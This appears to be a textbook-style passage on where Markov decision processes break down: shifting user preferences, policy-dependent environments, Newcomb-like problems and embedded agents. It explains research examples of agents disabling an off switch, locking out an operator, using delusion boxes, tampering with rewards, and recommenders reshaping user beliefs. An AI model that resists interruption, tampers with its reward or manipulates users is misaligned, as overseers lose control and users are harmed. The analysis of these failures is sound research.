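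A strict priority violates continuity. If the owner will accept no extra risk of injury for any profit, no gamble that adds such a risk can be exactly as good as a safe but less profitable day. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) characterises goals like this with an ordered list of rewards, where the agent uses each reward only to break ties in the ones before it. The best policies for these goals keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, unlike the best policies for problems with limits on averages.

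Whether an agent meets the task "always be able to return to the start" depends on more than its history, because two agents can have identical histories when only one of them could have gone back. In a known environment, the designer can work out which states allow no return and penalise them, but Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses the task in every environment. A related failure in the 2021 paper is a task that prescribes an action in a state the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce the same history, so Bowling and his co-authors do not count the difference as part of a goal. That seems right if the agent's world is exactly as modelled, but a designer who worries about accidents may still care what the agent would do if something unexpected put it in that state.

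Markov rewards remain standard because the Bellman equation applies to them directly. Abel and Ho compare them with a range of alternatives and describe the choice as a trade-off between the goals a formalism can express and how easy it is to compute with. Learning algorithms already exist for many of the goals that a single reward can't express.

### A user whose preferences change

So far the goal has been hard to write down but has stayed the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study AI systems that serve people whose preferences change, sometimes because of the system itself, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Their model, the dynamic reward MDP, adds to the usual states and actions a set of mental states θ, which include whatever affects a person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition probabilities give the next state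 and the next mental state together, so an action can change both.

Each mental state has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores every possible event, including events that happen while the person is in another mental state. A person can therefore judge today what an AI system should do to them after they change their mind. Carroll and his co-authors call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under the reward functions of all the mental states the person could reach.

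In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone, which returns him to his original views. With his original views, Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10, but as a believer he scores them at 100 and −100.

Suppose we score each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment, which is called real-time reward. The first exposure scores −100 and every later one scores 100, because by then Bob is a believer. Over two steps, exposing him every time totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and the gap keeps growing with more steps. The table compares other ways of scoring the same ten steps.

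| Whose preferences score the ten steps | Always expose Bob | Never expose Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | 800 | 100 |
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 100 |
| The believer's, throughout | 1,000 | −1,000 |

This can happen even if the system has no intention to manipulate. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over a long period comes close to using real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Carroll and his co-authors prove that when preferences can change only once, real-time reward always favours the change over a long enough period, if the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any available without it.

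Shortening the period over which the system plans removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait earns the most reward over a single step, and the user's loss of trust shows up only over a longer period. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait.

### Fixing the first preferences

One remedy is to score everything by the user's initial preferences, so that the system gains nothing by changing them. In Bob's case this works if he starts with his original views. But if he starts as a believer, the best policy under this scoring is to keep exposing him. If he stopped believing by chance, the system would turn him back into a believer, against his wishes at that time. Retraining the system on new feedback might not free him, because while he is a believer he would ask for more of the same.

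Scoring by the first preferences doesn't even guarantee that the system won't change them. Carroll et al. adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be unhappy as one. An assistant that serves his ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then dislikes his life, giving it a reward of −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his former self would have approved.

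They compare eight notions of alignment. Several use an inaction policy, in which the system does nothing, as the baseline for what would have happened without it.

| Notion | How it scores the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the user's preferences at each step | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | By the user's preferences at the end | Ignores any objection the user had earlier |
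| Initial reward | By the user's preferences at the start | Locks them in, and can still change the user |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences the user would have had without the system | Can't help the user to develop further |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time reward, but preferences must evolve as they would without the system | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | By the present step alone | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
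| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the user could reach; each must rate the system at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD also requires that no other permitted policy be better by one set of preferences without being worse by another. In Bob's case it forbids every exposure, because his original self objects. It would likewise block a useful system if even one possible version of the user preferred not to have it. It also needs a clear definition of doing nothing, which is hard to give for a recommender system that has to show something.

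### Whether a larger state settles the question

When the Markov property appears to fail, Powell replies that the state must have left something out. The same reply seems to apply here. Bob's mental state affects his rewards, so we can include it in the state and recover an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward function. Carroll and his co-authors agree that this works once somebody has chosen an objective. They prove it by putting the full history in the state and giving zero reward until the end, when the reward is the objective's score for that history. But they deny that this helps anyone choose the objective.

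In Bob's example, the enlarged state has two values, original and believer, and the agent can either expose Bob or leave him alone, so the reward function consists of four numbers. Real-time reward assigns −100 to exposing the original Bob, 10 to leaving him alone, 100 to exposing the believer and −100 to leaving the believer alone. Scoring by Bob's original preferences gives −100, 10, −100 and 10, in the same order. Both reward functions are Markov and stationary, and the transition probabilities are the same, yet the best policies are opposite. We know how Bob changes and what each version of him wants, but we still have to choose between the two reward functions.

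Real-time reward also relies on measuring the utilities of both versions of Bob on one scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fixes a person's utilities only up to a change of scale, so we can divide all the believer's numbers by 100 without changing his preferences. Exposing Bob then scores −91 over ten steps and is never worthwhile, however long the process lasts. The two Bobs still disagree about what the system should do, but exposure came out best partly because of the units used.

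Carroll and his co-authors give a second story with exactly the same numbers as the one about conspiracy videos. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and wants no nudges from her AI personal trainer. If the trainer nudges her anyway, she feels energetic and is glad of it. Many people would approve of the nudge and condemn the conspiracy videos, so no formula that uses only the numbers can give the answer they want in both cases. A richer model could distinguish the stories by recording facts the numbers omit, such as which beliefs are true and which habits are healthy. The designer would still have to decide that truth and health outweigh what the user says.

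Another reply is that each person has one true set of preferences behind the changing ones. To find it, a designer would have to correct people's feedback for all their biases, or question people in an ideal state of knowledge and calm. Researchers have shown that the first is impossible in general from behaviour alone, and nobody reaches the ideal state that the second requires.

Later work mostly accepts the problem but disagrees about what to do. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines whether AI should follow people's earlier or later moral preferences when these shift over time. It finds that methods that learn only from choices are poor at showing how and why a person changed. Likewise, a log of Bob's clicks would look much the same whether argument or manipulation had persuaded him.

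*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models lock-in. The more strongly AI systems in the model anchor to people's past preferences, the worse off the population is, and quickly updating the systems' picture of their users undoes part of the damage. But quick updating brings the system closer to scoring by present preferences, which favoured influence in Bob's case. The paper also cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to weigh the values of a person's past, present and future selves together. This avoids both extremes, but somebody must set the weights, and the system's actions help to determine which future self there will be.

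*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) objects that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and that influence on preferences is neither avoidable nor always bad. It proposes letting the system pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being, within limits on how it may change the user. One limit restricts conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, does not reject what happened. Bob's conversion would pass this second test, because the believer is content with it. The proposal therefore depends on its other limits, including one on manipulation, and on how strictly they are set.

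## Environments that react to the policy itself

An ordinary MDP lets the environment react to the agent's actions but not to its policy, so it can't describe customers who pay the workshop owner less because she never repairs her machine. It could describe how Bob came to believe conspiracy theories, because he was reacting to what the system had shown him.

An environment is policy-dependent, or performative, if its transition probabilities P_π(s′ | s, a) or rewards R_π(s, a) depend on the agent's whole policy π as well as on the state and action. Each fixed π defines an ordinary MDP, M(π).

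Such environments are common wherever people know something about the system they deal with. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), describe viewers who would like to watch a cat video but skip it because they would soon be recommended too many others. They also cite reports that human drivers bully self-driving cars because the drivers know the cars are timid. A traffic-routing policy changes where congestion forms. Opponents in a game study a player's habits, and other learners adapt between episodes, as Malenfant's peers did. In the extreme case, someone predicts the agent's choices by reading its source code.

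### The best reply and the best commitment

Suppose other drivers want to cut in front of a self-driving car, which can yield (action a) or hold its place (action b). The drivers know the car's policy and cut in more often if it always yields. The payoffs are invented.

| Policy the other drivers expect | Payoff for yielding (a) | Payoff for holding (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 2 | 1 |
| Always hold | 4 | 3 |

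A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy in the environment that it induces. Yielding earns more in both the top and bottom rows, so "always yield" is stable and "always hold" is not. A policy is performatively optimal if it earns the most once we count its own effect on the environment. "Always hold" is optimal here despite being unstable, because it earns 3 and "always yield" earns 2.

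Many companies would look for a policy by retraining, which means measuring payoffs under the current policy, switching to the policy that would do best at those payoffs, and repeating. Suppose the car starts by always holding its place, for a payoff of 3. Occasional trials show that yielding would have a payoff of 4, so the next version always yields. Drivers notice, and the payoff from yielding drops to 2. Holding would now have a payoff of only 1, so retraining stops at always yielding. The car ends up with a lower payoff than it started with, even though each step followed the evidence.

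A randomised experiment would lead to the same bad recommendation. If the car chose its driving style at random each morning, yielding would beat holding by 1, because other drivers couldn't know that day's style. The experiment measures the effect of an action while drivers' expectations stay fixed, but the company needs to know the effect of a policy, which changes those expectations.

### Predictions that change what they predict

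Research on this gap began with prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it predicts a default, and the high rate makes default more likely. In the paper's framework, the distribution of data depends on which model is deployed, and a model is stable if it is the best predictor of the data that results from deploying it.

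One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With one choice of parameters, a forecast that the coin will land on its favoured side with probability 0.5 + θ makes the true probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable forecast is 0.75, which is exactly right once someone has made it. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 0.83, although the coin then lands on that side only 77% of the time. This forecast is overconfident, but it makes the coin easier to predict, which reduces the expected error by more than the overconfidence adds.

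Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved. Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance between any two starting models by a fixed factor, just as each use of the Bellman equation shrinks the gap between two guesses at V. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. Suppose an outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, as might happen if drivers avoided every road that was forecast to be busy. The retrained forecast then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable forecast exists.

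They also showed that stable and optimal models are close together when the reaction is weak, so retraining is reasonable in that case. In the car example the reaction is strong, because a change in the drivers' expectations changes every payoff by 2, while the choice of action changes it by only 1.

### From predictions to policies

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the idea to MDPs in which both rewards and transitions depend on the policy. Reactive transitions add a difficulty that prediction doesn't have, because they change how often each policy visits each state, so the set of achievable outcomes changes every time the agent retrains.

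Mandal and colleagues proved that a stable solution exists if rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy. Their guarantee that retraining reaches it requires subtracting a large penalty for spending time unevenly across states and actions. Suppose a problem of the workshop's size has two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1. If the sensitivity of both rewards and transitions is 0.01, the penalty's weight has to exceed about 40,000. The penalty is then at least 500,000, while the total reward is at most 10, so the policy that retraining is guaranteed to reach spreads its time as evenly as it can and almost ignores the reward.

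Mandal and colleagues also tested retraining with much smaller penalties. In their grid world, a learner steers towards a goal while other agents can overrule its moves at a cost. With a penalty weight of 1, retraining did not settle when the other agents responded sharply to small differences in the learner's policy. When they responded more gently, it settled only if the weight was large enough.

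The same loop can arise even when the world doesn't react to the policy. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) considers an agent that refits its model of the world to the data its latest policy collected. The model it plans with then depends on its policy, much as the workshop owner learned nothing more about good machines once she stopped repairing hers. The loop is harmless if every policy visits every state and the agent's model can represent the truth, because the policy then affects only how quickly the agent learns each part of the world.

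Retraining aims for stable policies, so finding optimal ones requires a different method. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first algorithm that provably finds an optimal policy in a number of trials that grows only polynomially with the required accuracy. The algorithm changes the current policy slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, evaluates each version in the environment it induces, and uses the difference between the results to choose the direction of the next update.

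In the car example, suppose the payoffs vary in proportion to how often drivers expect the car to yield. A car that yields with probability p earns 3 − p on average. Trying p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 gives averages of 2.6 and 2.4, so the algorithm moves towards holding, although yielding looks better within each trial.

To halve its error, the algorithm needs about 16 times as many policy evaluations, and the environment must have adjusted to the new policy before each one. The proof also assumes that the environment reacts smoothly, that every policy visits every state often enough, and that a bonus for random behaviour outweighs the environment's reaction. The algorithm finds the policy that is best when the bonus is counted. If the bonus in the car example had a weight of 2, that policy would still yield 38% of the time and earn 2.62 instead of 3. In Chen and Huang's simulation, the algorithm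 reached higher values than retraining, both with the bonus and without it.

### Local and global stability

All these guarantees assume that the environment reacts smoothly, but drivers, opponents and rules with thresholds often don't. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes this assumption for prediction by letting the learner pick at random from a set of models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have predicted better, on average, on the data the mixture produced.

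They proved that any learning algorithm with vanishing average regret produces a nearly stable mixture, however the population reacts. Retraining on all past data instead of only the latest is one such algorithm when the loss is sufficiently curved. In the example where forecasts jumped between 0 and 1, this retraining makes them approach one half. A follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), looks for stable mixtures that require deploying fewer models.

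Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether mixtures of policies work as well in MDPs. Suppose we deploy each policy in the mixture, let the environment react, and then freeze the result. The mixture is globally stable if no single policy, used in place of all of them, would earn more on average across the frozen environments. It is locally stable if a small shift towards any other policy would bring no gain, to a first approximation.

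Local stability requires no assumptions about how the environment reacts. Mandal's algorithm raises the probability of actions that have recently done well in each state, with more weight on states that the current policy visits often. The gap between local stability and the mixture of all the policies it has tried is bounded by a term that shrinks at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds. With two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after about 700,000 deployments, on a scale where the highest possible value is 10.

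Global stability can be impossible. Mandal proves this with an example generated with help from the AI model Fable 5. An agent must pass ten stages to earn a reward, and at each stage it chooses action 1 or action 2. In world A, action 1 is always safe and action 2 ends the run with probability 0.2. In world B, the actions are reversed. The environment is whichever world the agent's policy does worse in.

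No policy gives the agent more than a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of surviving all ten stages in the world the environment picks for that policy. Choosing at random at every stage achieves this. If the worlds are instead held fixed when the policy changes, the policies "always 1" and "always 2" have an average survival probability of 55% in either world, because the agent survives for certain under one and with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, under the other. Whatever mixture the agent used, at least one of these two policies would therefore have done much better in the fixed worlds, so no mixture is globally stable.

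Small changes to the policy do not reveal this. Suppose the agent mixes two policies that choose almost at random, one leaning slightly towards each action, so that it faces each world half the time. Changing the action at one stage makes that stage safe in one world and riskier in the other, and the effects cancel. Changing the action at all ten stages gives certain survival half the time, which is much better than facing the average risk at all ten. With only one stage, the local and global tests would agree.

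Mandal's positive result for global stability assumes that no policy can move the transition probabilities further than ε_P from some fixed reference, but it lets the rewards react in any way. A similar algorithm then reduces the global gap to a floor of γε_P/(1 − γ)³. This guarantee is weak unless ε_P is tiny. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.1, the floor is 90, although the total reward can't exceed 10.

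He also proves a lower bound of γε_P/(8(1 − γ)), or 0.11 with the same numbers. He concludes that a floor is unavoidable for an agent that learns only from its own experience, but the theorem applies only to agents that have seen at most K/(24ε_P²) runs, where K is the number of actions. For 20 actions, that is 83 runs. The agent in the proof also makes only one decision, so its local and global gaps are equal, and the algorithm for local stability would eventually close them. A two-stage version of the survival example has a floor that no amount of data can remove, but it is much lower, at about 0.005. The true limit for long problems therefore lies somewhere in a very wide range.

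### Newcomb's problem and value-based learning

The car's payoffs have the structure of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it expects you to take that box alone. Whatever the predictor has done, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, just as yielding gives the car a payoff 1 higher in each row. But people who take only the opaque box usually get $1,000,000, while people who take both usually get $1,000. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes this as a conflict between the principles of choosing whatever is better in every case and maximising expected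 utility.

Bell and colleagues studied how ordinary value-based learning algorithms behave in such problems. These algorithms estimate the value of each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable, a term from philosophical decision theory, if every action it takes is the best one available given that the agent follows that policy. In a problem with one state, ratifiability is the same as performative stability.

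They proved that if such an agent keeps exploring and its policy converges, the policy must be ratifiable. If the policy took an inferior action, the agent's estimates would eventually reflect this and its policy would change. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. In their version, that policy earns 5 and taking one box earns 10, so a well-designed learner that converges earns half of what it could.

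The Bellman equation also fails here. In the car example, the optimal policy is always to hold, which gives a reward of 3. But yielding has a reward of 4 in the same row, so the optimal policy doesn't satisfy the Bellman equation. Every finite MDP with discounting has a deterministic optimal policy, but some policy-dependent problems don't.

In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death can predict the traveller's policy and goes to the city where he expects to find the traveller. If survival gives a reward of 10, always choosing the same city gives 0, while a fair coin toss gives 5 on average. The coin toss is ratifiable, but an agent that takes the action it rates highest except for occasional random exploration can't learn it. Such an agent never gives both cities equal probability, so its policy never converges.

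Agents whose probability of choosing an action rises smoothly with its estimated value can do better. In simulations of a version where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two times in three, they usually found that policy if they became less random slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also built a problem with three actions in which such learners move away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they come near it, and proved that their policies almost surely never converge. They suspect the same is true in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move as often as the agent does, when a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. In simulations, the agents kept switching from one favourite move to another, and each phase lasted longer than the one before.

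An agent can avoid these failures by assigning values to whole policies instead of individual actions. Earlier work cited by Bell and colleagues shows that such an agent learns to choose the best policy among those it considers. It would learn to take one box, because it would compare the results of a policy of taking one box with those of a policy of taking two.

### Putting the policy into the state

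Powell would add the missing variable to the state. Here that variable is the policy, or whatever information the environment has about it, and how hard it is to add depends on how the environment gets that information.

Sometimes nothing needs to be added to the state. Bell and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem is an ordinary MDP if the predictor foresees the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. Suppose other drivers correctly foresee what the car will do with probability q. Yielding then pays 4 − 2q on average and holding pays 1 + 2q, so the car should hold if q is above 0.75. Each action has a fixed average reward, so a standard learner would find the right policy, even though the action doesn't cause the drivers' expectation.

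If other drivers learn from what the car has done, its reputation can serve as the state. Suppose they expect the car to do today what it did yesterday. Yielding today gains 1 and lowers tomorrow's payoff by 2, whatever the car does tomorrow, so the car should hold whenever its daily discount factor is above 0.5. The problem is an ordinary MDP, and its solution for a patient agent is the performatively optimal policy. The company's retraining went wrong because it compared payoffs within a single environment and ignored how its choice of policy would affect the next environment.

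In practice, the other drivers' expectations would change more slowly, and the company could see them only indirectly. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) models this kind of lag with an environment that depends on both its own previous condition and the deployed policy. If the agent can't observe that condition, it faces the same difficulties as in a POMDP.

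An environment that can inspect the policy directly can respond to more than the agent's past behaviour. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that simulates the agent and gives a reward of 1 if the agent would have taken the same action had all its past rewards been zero, and −1 otherwise. Two agents with identical histories can receive different rewards because they would have acted differently if their past rewards had been zero. The complete history is a Markov state in any environment that receives only actions, but here it isn't one for a modeller who doesn't know which agent is acting.

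The policy then has to be part of the model. The simplest way is to treat choosing a policy as a single action, whose reward is the policy's value in the environment it induces. This restores an ordinary decision problem with fixed rewards, because the rule that assigns an environment to each policy doesn't change. But a problem with 20 states and two actions has over a million deterministic policies, and infinitely many that randomise. The agent can learn about one policy from trying another only if the environment reacts similarly to similar policies. Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be rewritten as reinforcement learning, but that this discards much of the structure that makes the problem tractable.

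The enlarged model must also stop the agent from reconsidering at each step. If the car maximises its payoff once drivers expect it to hold, it yields to get 4 instead of 3. Drivers who can read its program will foresee this, so they will never expect it to hold. The car can get a payoff of 3 only if the company fixes the policy in advance and the program then follows it, even when another action would give a higher payoff.

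## The boundary between agent and environment

Other drivers may be able to read a self-driving car's program, but they can't rewrite it, and the car's calculations don't wear out the road. In those respects the car is still a separate agent, as an MDP requires. Whether the car counts as separate depends partly on where the modeller draws the boundary between agent and environment.

### Where the line goes

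In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. By this rule, the agent is only a small part of a robot. The motors and mechanical linkages belong to the environment, because the load and the battery limit how fast a motor can turn. The cameras and touch sensors do too, because the agent can't choose what they register. The agent is the process that picks the signals, such as the voltages that go to the motors.

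Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent, even when a chip in the robot's own body computes it, because that computation defines the task. A robot that earns 1 for each empty can it collects would have no reason to look for cans if it could set its own reward. The boundary is a modelling assumption, and it doesn't stop a real robot from tampering with the chip.

The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. For example, a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

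The rule leaves some choice about where to draw the boundary. A driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the turning forces on the tyres, or decisions about where to go. Sutton and Barto ask readers, in an exercise, whether one of these is right or the choice is free. Applying the rule strictly keeps moving the boundary inwards, because a driver can't move a tired arm arbitrarily either. They write that, in practice, choosing the states, actions and rewards for a task settles the boundary.

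### What changes when the line moves

A program that plays video games typically shrinks each screen image before a neural network estimates the value of each action. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that we can count the shrinking as part of the agent or part of the environment. The program behaves the same either way, but the optimal values generally differ because the full image may contain details that the small one lacks.

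The workshop shows the same effect. Suppose the machine has a gauge that shows whether it is faulty, but a filtering program discards the readings and passes on only the quality of each item. If the filter is part of the agent, the agent sees the gauge, and a good machine is worth 78.4 under the best policy. If the filter is part of the environment, the agent sees only the items, and the best policy is worth 72.7. The fixed policy of repairing after every defective item is worth 67.8 in both cases, since we can estimate its value by following it many times and averaging the totals. Jiang lists the optimal policy, its value and the Bellman update among the quantities that depend on the boundary, and the expected return of a fixed policy as one that does not.

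The placement of the boundary affects theorems about learning. In Jiang's smallest example, a learner meets two situations, A and B, equally often. It has only one action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and its only hypothesis is that the action is worth 0.5 everywhere. If A and B are separate states, the hypothesis is wrong in both, and a standard theorem guarantees only a reward of at least −0.5, which is uninformative because rewards are never negative. If a processing step on the environment's side of the boundary merges A and B, there is one state with a random reward, the hypothesis is correct, and the theorem guarantees 0.5. The learner's data and calculations are the same in both cases. Jiang proposes stating a theorem's conditions as averages over data that the learner could collect, so that they never refer to individual states.

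At one extreme, the state includes everything that determines future random events, such as the contents of a computer's random number generator. Every transition is then deterministic, and the optimal value is that of an agent who knows the result of every random event in advance. Jiang shows that such an agent can be a useless teacher. Suppose a game ends with the toss of a biased coin that the player can't see. The player wins by naming the side it landed on, and good play earlier in the game makes the bias stronger. An expert who can see the coin always wins, so it has no reason to play well earlier, and a student who copies it learns nothing useful.

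### Agency and the choice of frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that even whether something is an agent depends on such choices. They start from four conditions in the literature on agency: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer must make a choice before applying each condition, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

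In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, the stick may or may not count as part of the person. The source of action also matters, since a bird flaps its own wings but a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. A formal test can find agents in a causal model, but its answer depends on which variables the modeller included. Goals are also ambiguous. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if 20 degrees were its goal, and a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. A fixed policy counts as adaptive if we look at how its actions change with the state, but not if we look at the rule, which never changes.

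Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument, without a formal definition of a frame or a proof. They leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of preferring the most useful description. Under their conclusion, an observer may draw the boundary around a thermostat or around the whole heating system, but whether anything the model leaves out crosses that boundary is still a physical question, not a matter of taste.

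### Five claims about a separate agent

Suppose the workshop owner's decisions are now made by a controller, a small computer mounted inside the machine's cabinet. Each period, it reads from a sensor whether the machine is faulty and chooses whether to run or repair it. Its reward comes from an item counter on the next shelf. An MDP treats the controller as separate from its environment, which involves five claims. Any one of them can be false while the other four are true.

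| Claim | How the controller can violate it |
|---|---|
| The agent's computation is not part of the state | Its processor heats the cabinet and wears the machine |
| Its actions are free choices | An operator cancels the repair it chose |
| Nothing but observations enters it | A power surge changes its memory |
| Its reward is computed out of its reach | It shares wiring with the item counter |
| Nothing can alter or end it | A technician reprograms it, or a fire destroys it |

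Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, say that any MDP implicitly assumes, among other things, that the agent chooses its actions freely. They consider these assumptions roughly right for people, animals and robots. That seems fair for most engineering problems, so the question is what happens when one of the assumptions is wrong enough to matter.

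### Calculations that wear the machine

Suppose a good machine turns faulty with probability 0.1 per period if the controller follows a stored rule, but with probability 0.3 if the controller calculates the best action each period, because calculating heats the cabinet. A good machine is then worth 60.2 under a controller that calculates every period and always chooses correctly, 66.3 under one that never calculates and never repairs, and 78.4 under one that follows the stored rule "repair when faulty". An MDP whose only actions are running and repairing can't represent this, because two controllers that take the same actions cause different amounts of wear.

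One remedy is to treat calculating as an action with its own effects. Sutton and Barto allow for purely mental actions, such as choosing what to think about. But the controller must then decide whether to calculate, and that decision may take calculation too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality avoids this regress by comparing whole programs. The best program is the one that collects the most reward when a given computer runs it for a limited time per step, and a default action is taken if the program hasn't chosen one in time. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, build on this idea but object that the computer is still outside the world the program acts on.

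### Actions that change after the agent chooses them

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the MDP with a function that gives the probability that each action is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, this equals the probability that the policy chooses the action. In the extended version, the function can also represent the effect of a safety constraint, a worn motor, or a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. Because the function may depend on the whole policy, the resulting environment can too.

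In an ordinary MDP, solving the Bellman equation gives the policy with the highest return. Langlois and Everitt prove that this can fail when the agent's actions may be modified before they are carried out. A method that tries out whole policies and keeps the most rewarding one takes every modification into account. Q-learning instead converges to the optimal values of the MDP without modifications, provided that every action continues to be carried out in every state. It updates the value of the action that was carried out, whoever chose it, and assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action next time.

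Suppose the operator cancels nine out of ten repairs and runs the machine instead. If the controller's policy is to repair every fault, a good machine is then worth about 71.0, but Q-learning still estimates its value at 78.4. If the controller could lock the operator out for a one-time penalty of 5, a method that searches for the most rewarding policy would do so, because 78.4 − 5 is more than 71.0. Q-learning would not, because its estimate is already 78.4 without the lockout.

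Ignoring the modification is useful when it is human oversight and harmful when it is damage. Langlois and Everitt trained several algorithms on two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In the other, drinking a bottle of whisky gave the agent a small reward but made many of its later moves random. Q-learning left the switch alone and drank the whisky. A search over whole policies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. So did a form of Sarsa (a relative of Q-learning) that updates its estimates using the next action actually carried out.

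A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by moving the boundary. If the learning algorithm records the move the agent chose instead of the move its body made while drunk, the randomness becomes part of the transition probabilities, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. This requires that the change to the agent's move depend only on the state and the agent's action probabilities in that state. The proofs also assume that the algorithm keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, so they don't directly cover large neural networks.

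### Rewards within the agent's reach

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) consider idealised agents, modelled on AIXI, with access to a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that alters the agent's observations in any way the agent specifies. If the reward is part of the observation, the agent can set it to its maximum of 1 at every step.

The argument compares two bounds. Let P be the agent's probability that the world contains such a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has a box and doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, since it gives the full reward of 1 whenever the box exists. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes full reward in any world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds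 sure that the box exists. If r is 0.9, the threshold is about 91%.

Agents with other goals may also rely on the box. An agent that wants to reach a goal defined by its observations can have the box display the goal, and one that wants to predict its observations can have the box produce a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing about the rest of the world from observations it has fabricated. Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results without formally proving them.

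Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward tampering, which they regard as one of the problems of embedded agency that Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant surveyed in 2019. An agent can change the reward function itself, by rewriting its code or influencing the people whose feedback trains it. It can also change the function's inputs. In some versions of Super Mario, certain sequences of moves let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent might use this to set its own score. In a 1954 experiment, rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains and forgot to eat.

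One way to model tampering with the reward function is to give the reward a parameter Θ that the agent's actions can change, and to distinguish it from the parameter of the reward the designer intended. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a grid world where reward parameters lie on tiles and switch between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them, though the designer intended the agent to stay off these tiles. If diamonds in the goal area count +1 and rocks −1, one diamond and two rocks score −1. After the agent switches the parameter for rocks, the same objects score 3.

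The model is still an MDP if Θ is part of the state, but its best policy may be to tamper. Suppose the controller can spend one period rewiring the item counter so that it records 10 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewiring the counter is worth 90, more than the 78.4 the controller can earn by looking after the machine. The Bellman equation still holds, but the reward no longer measures what the owner wanted.

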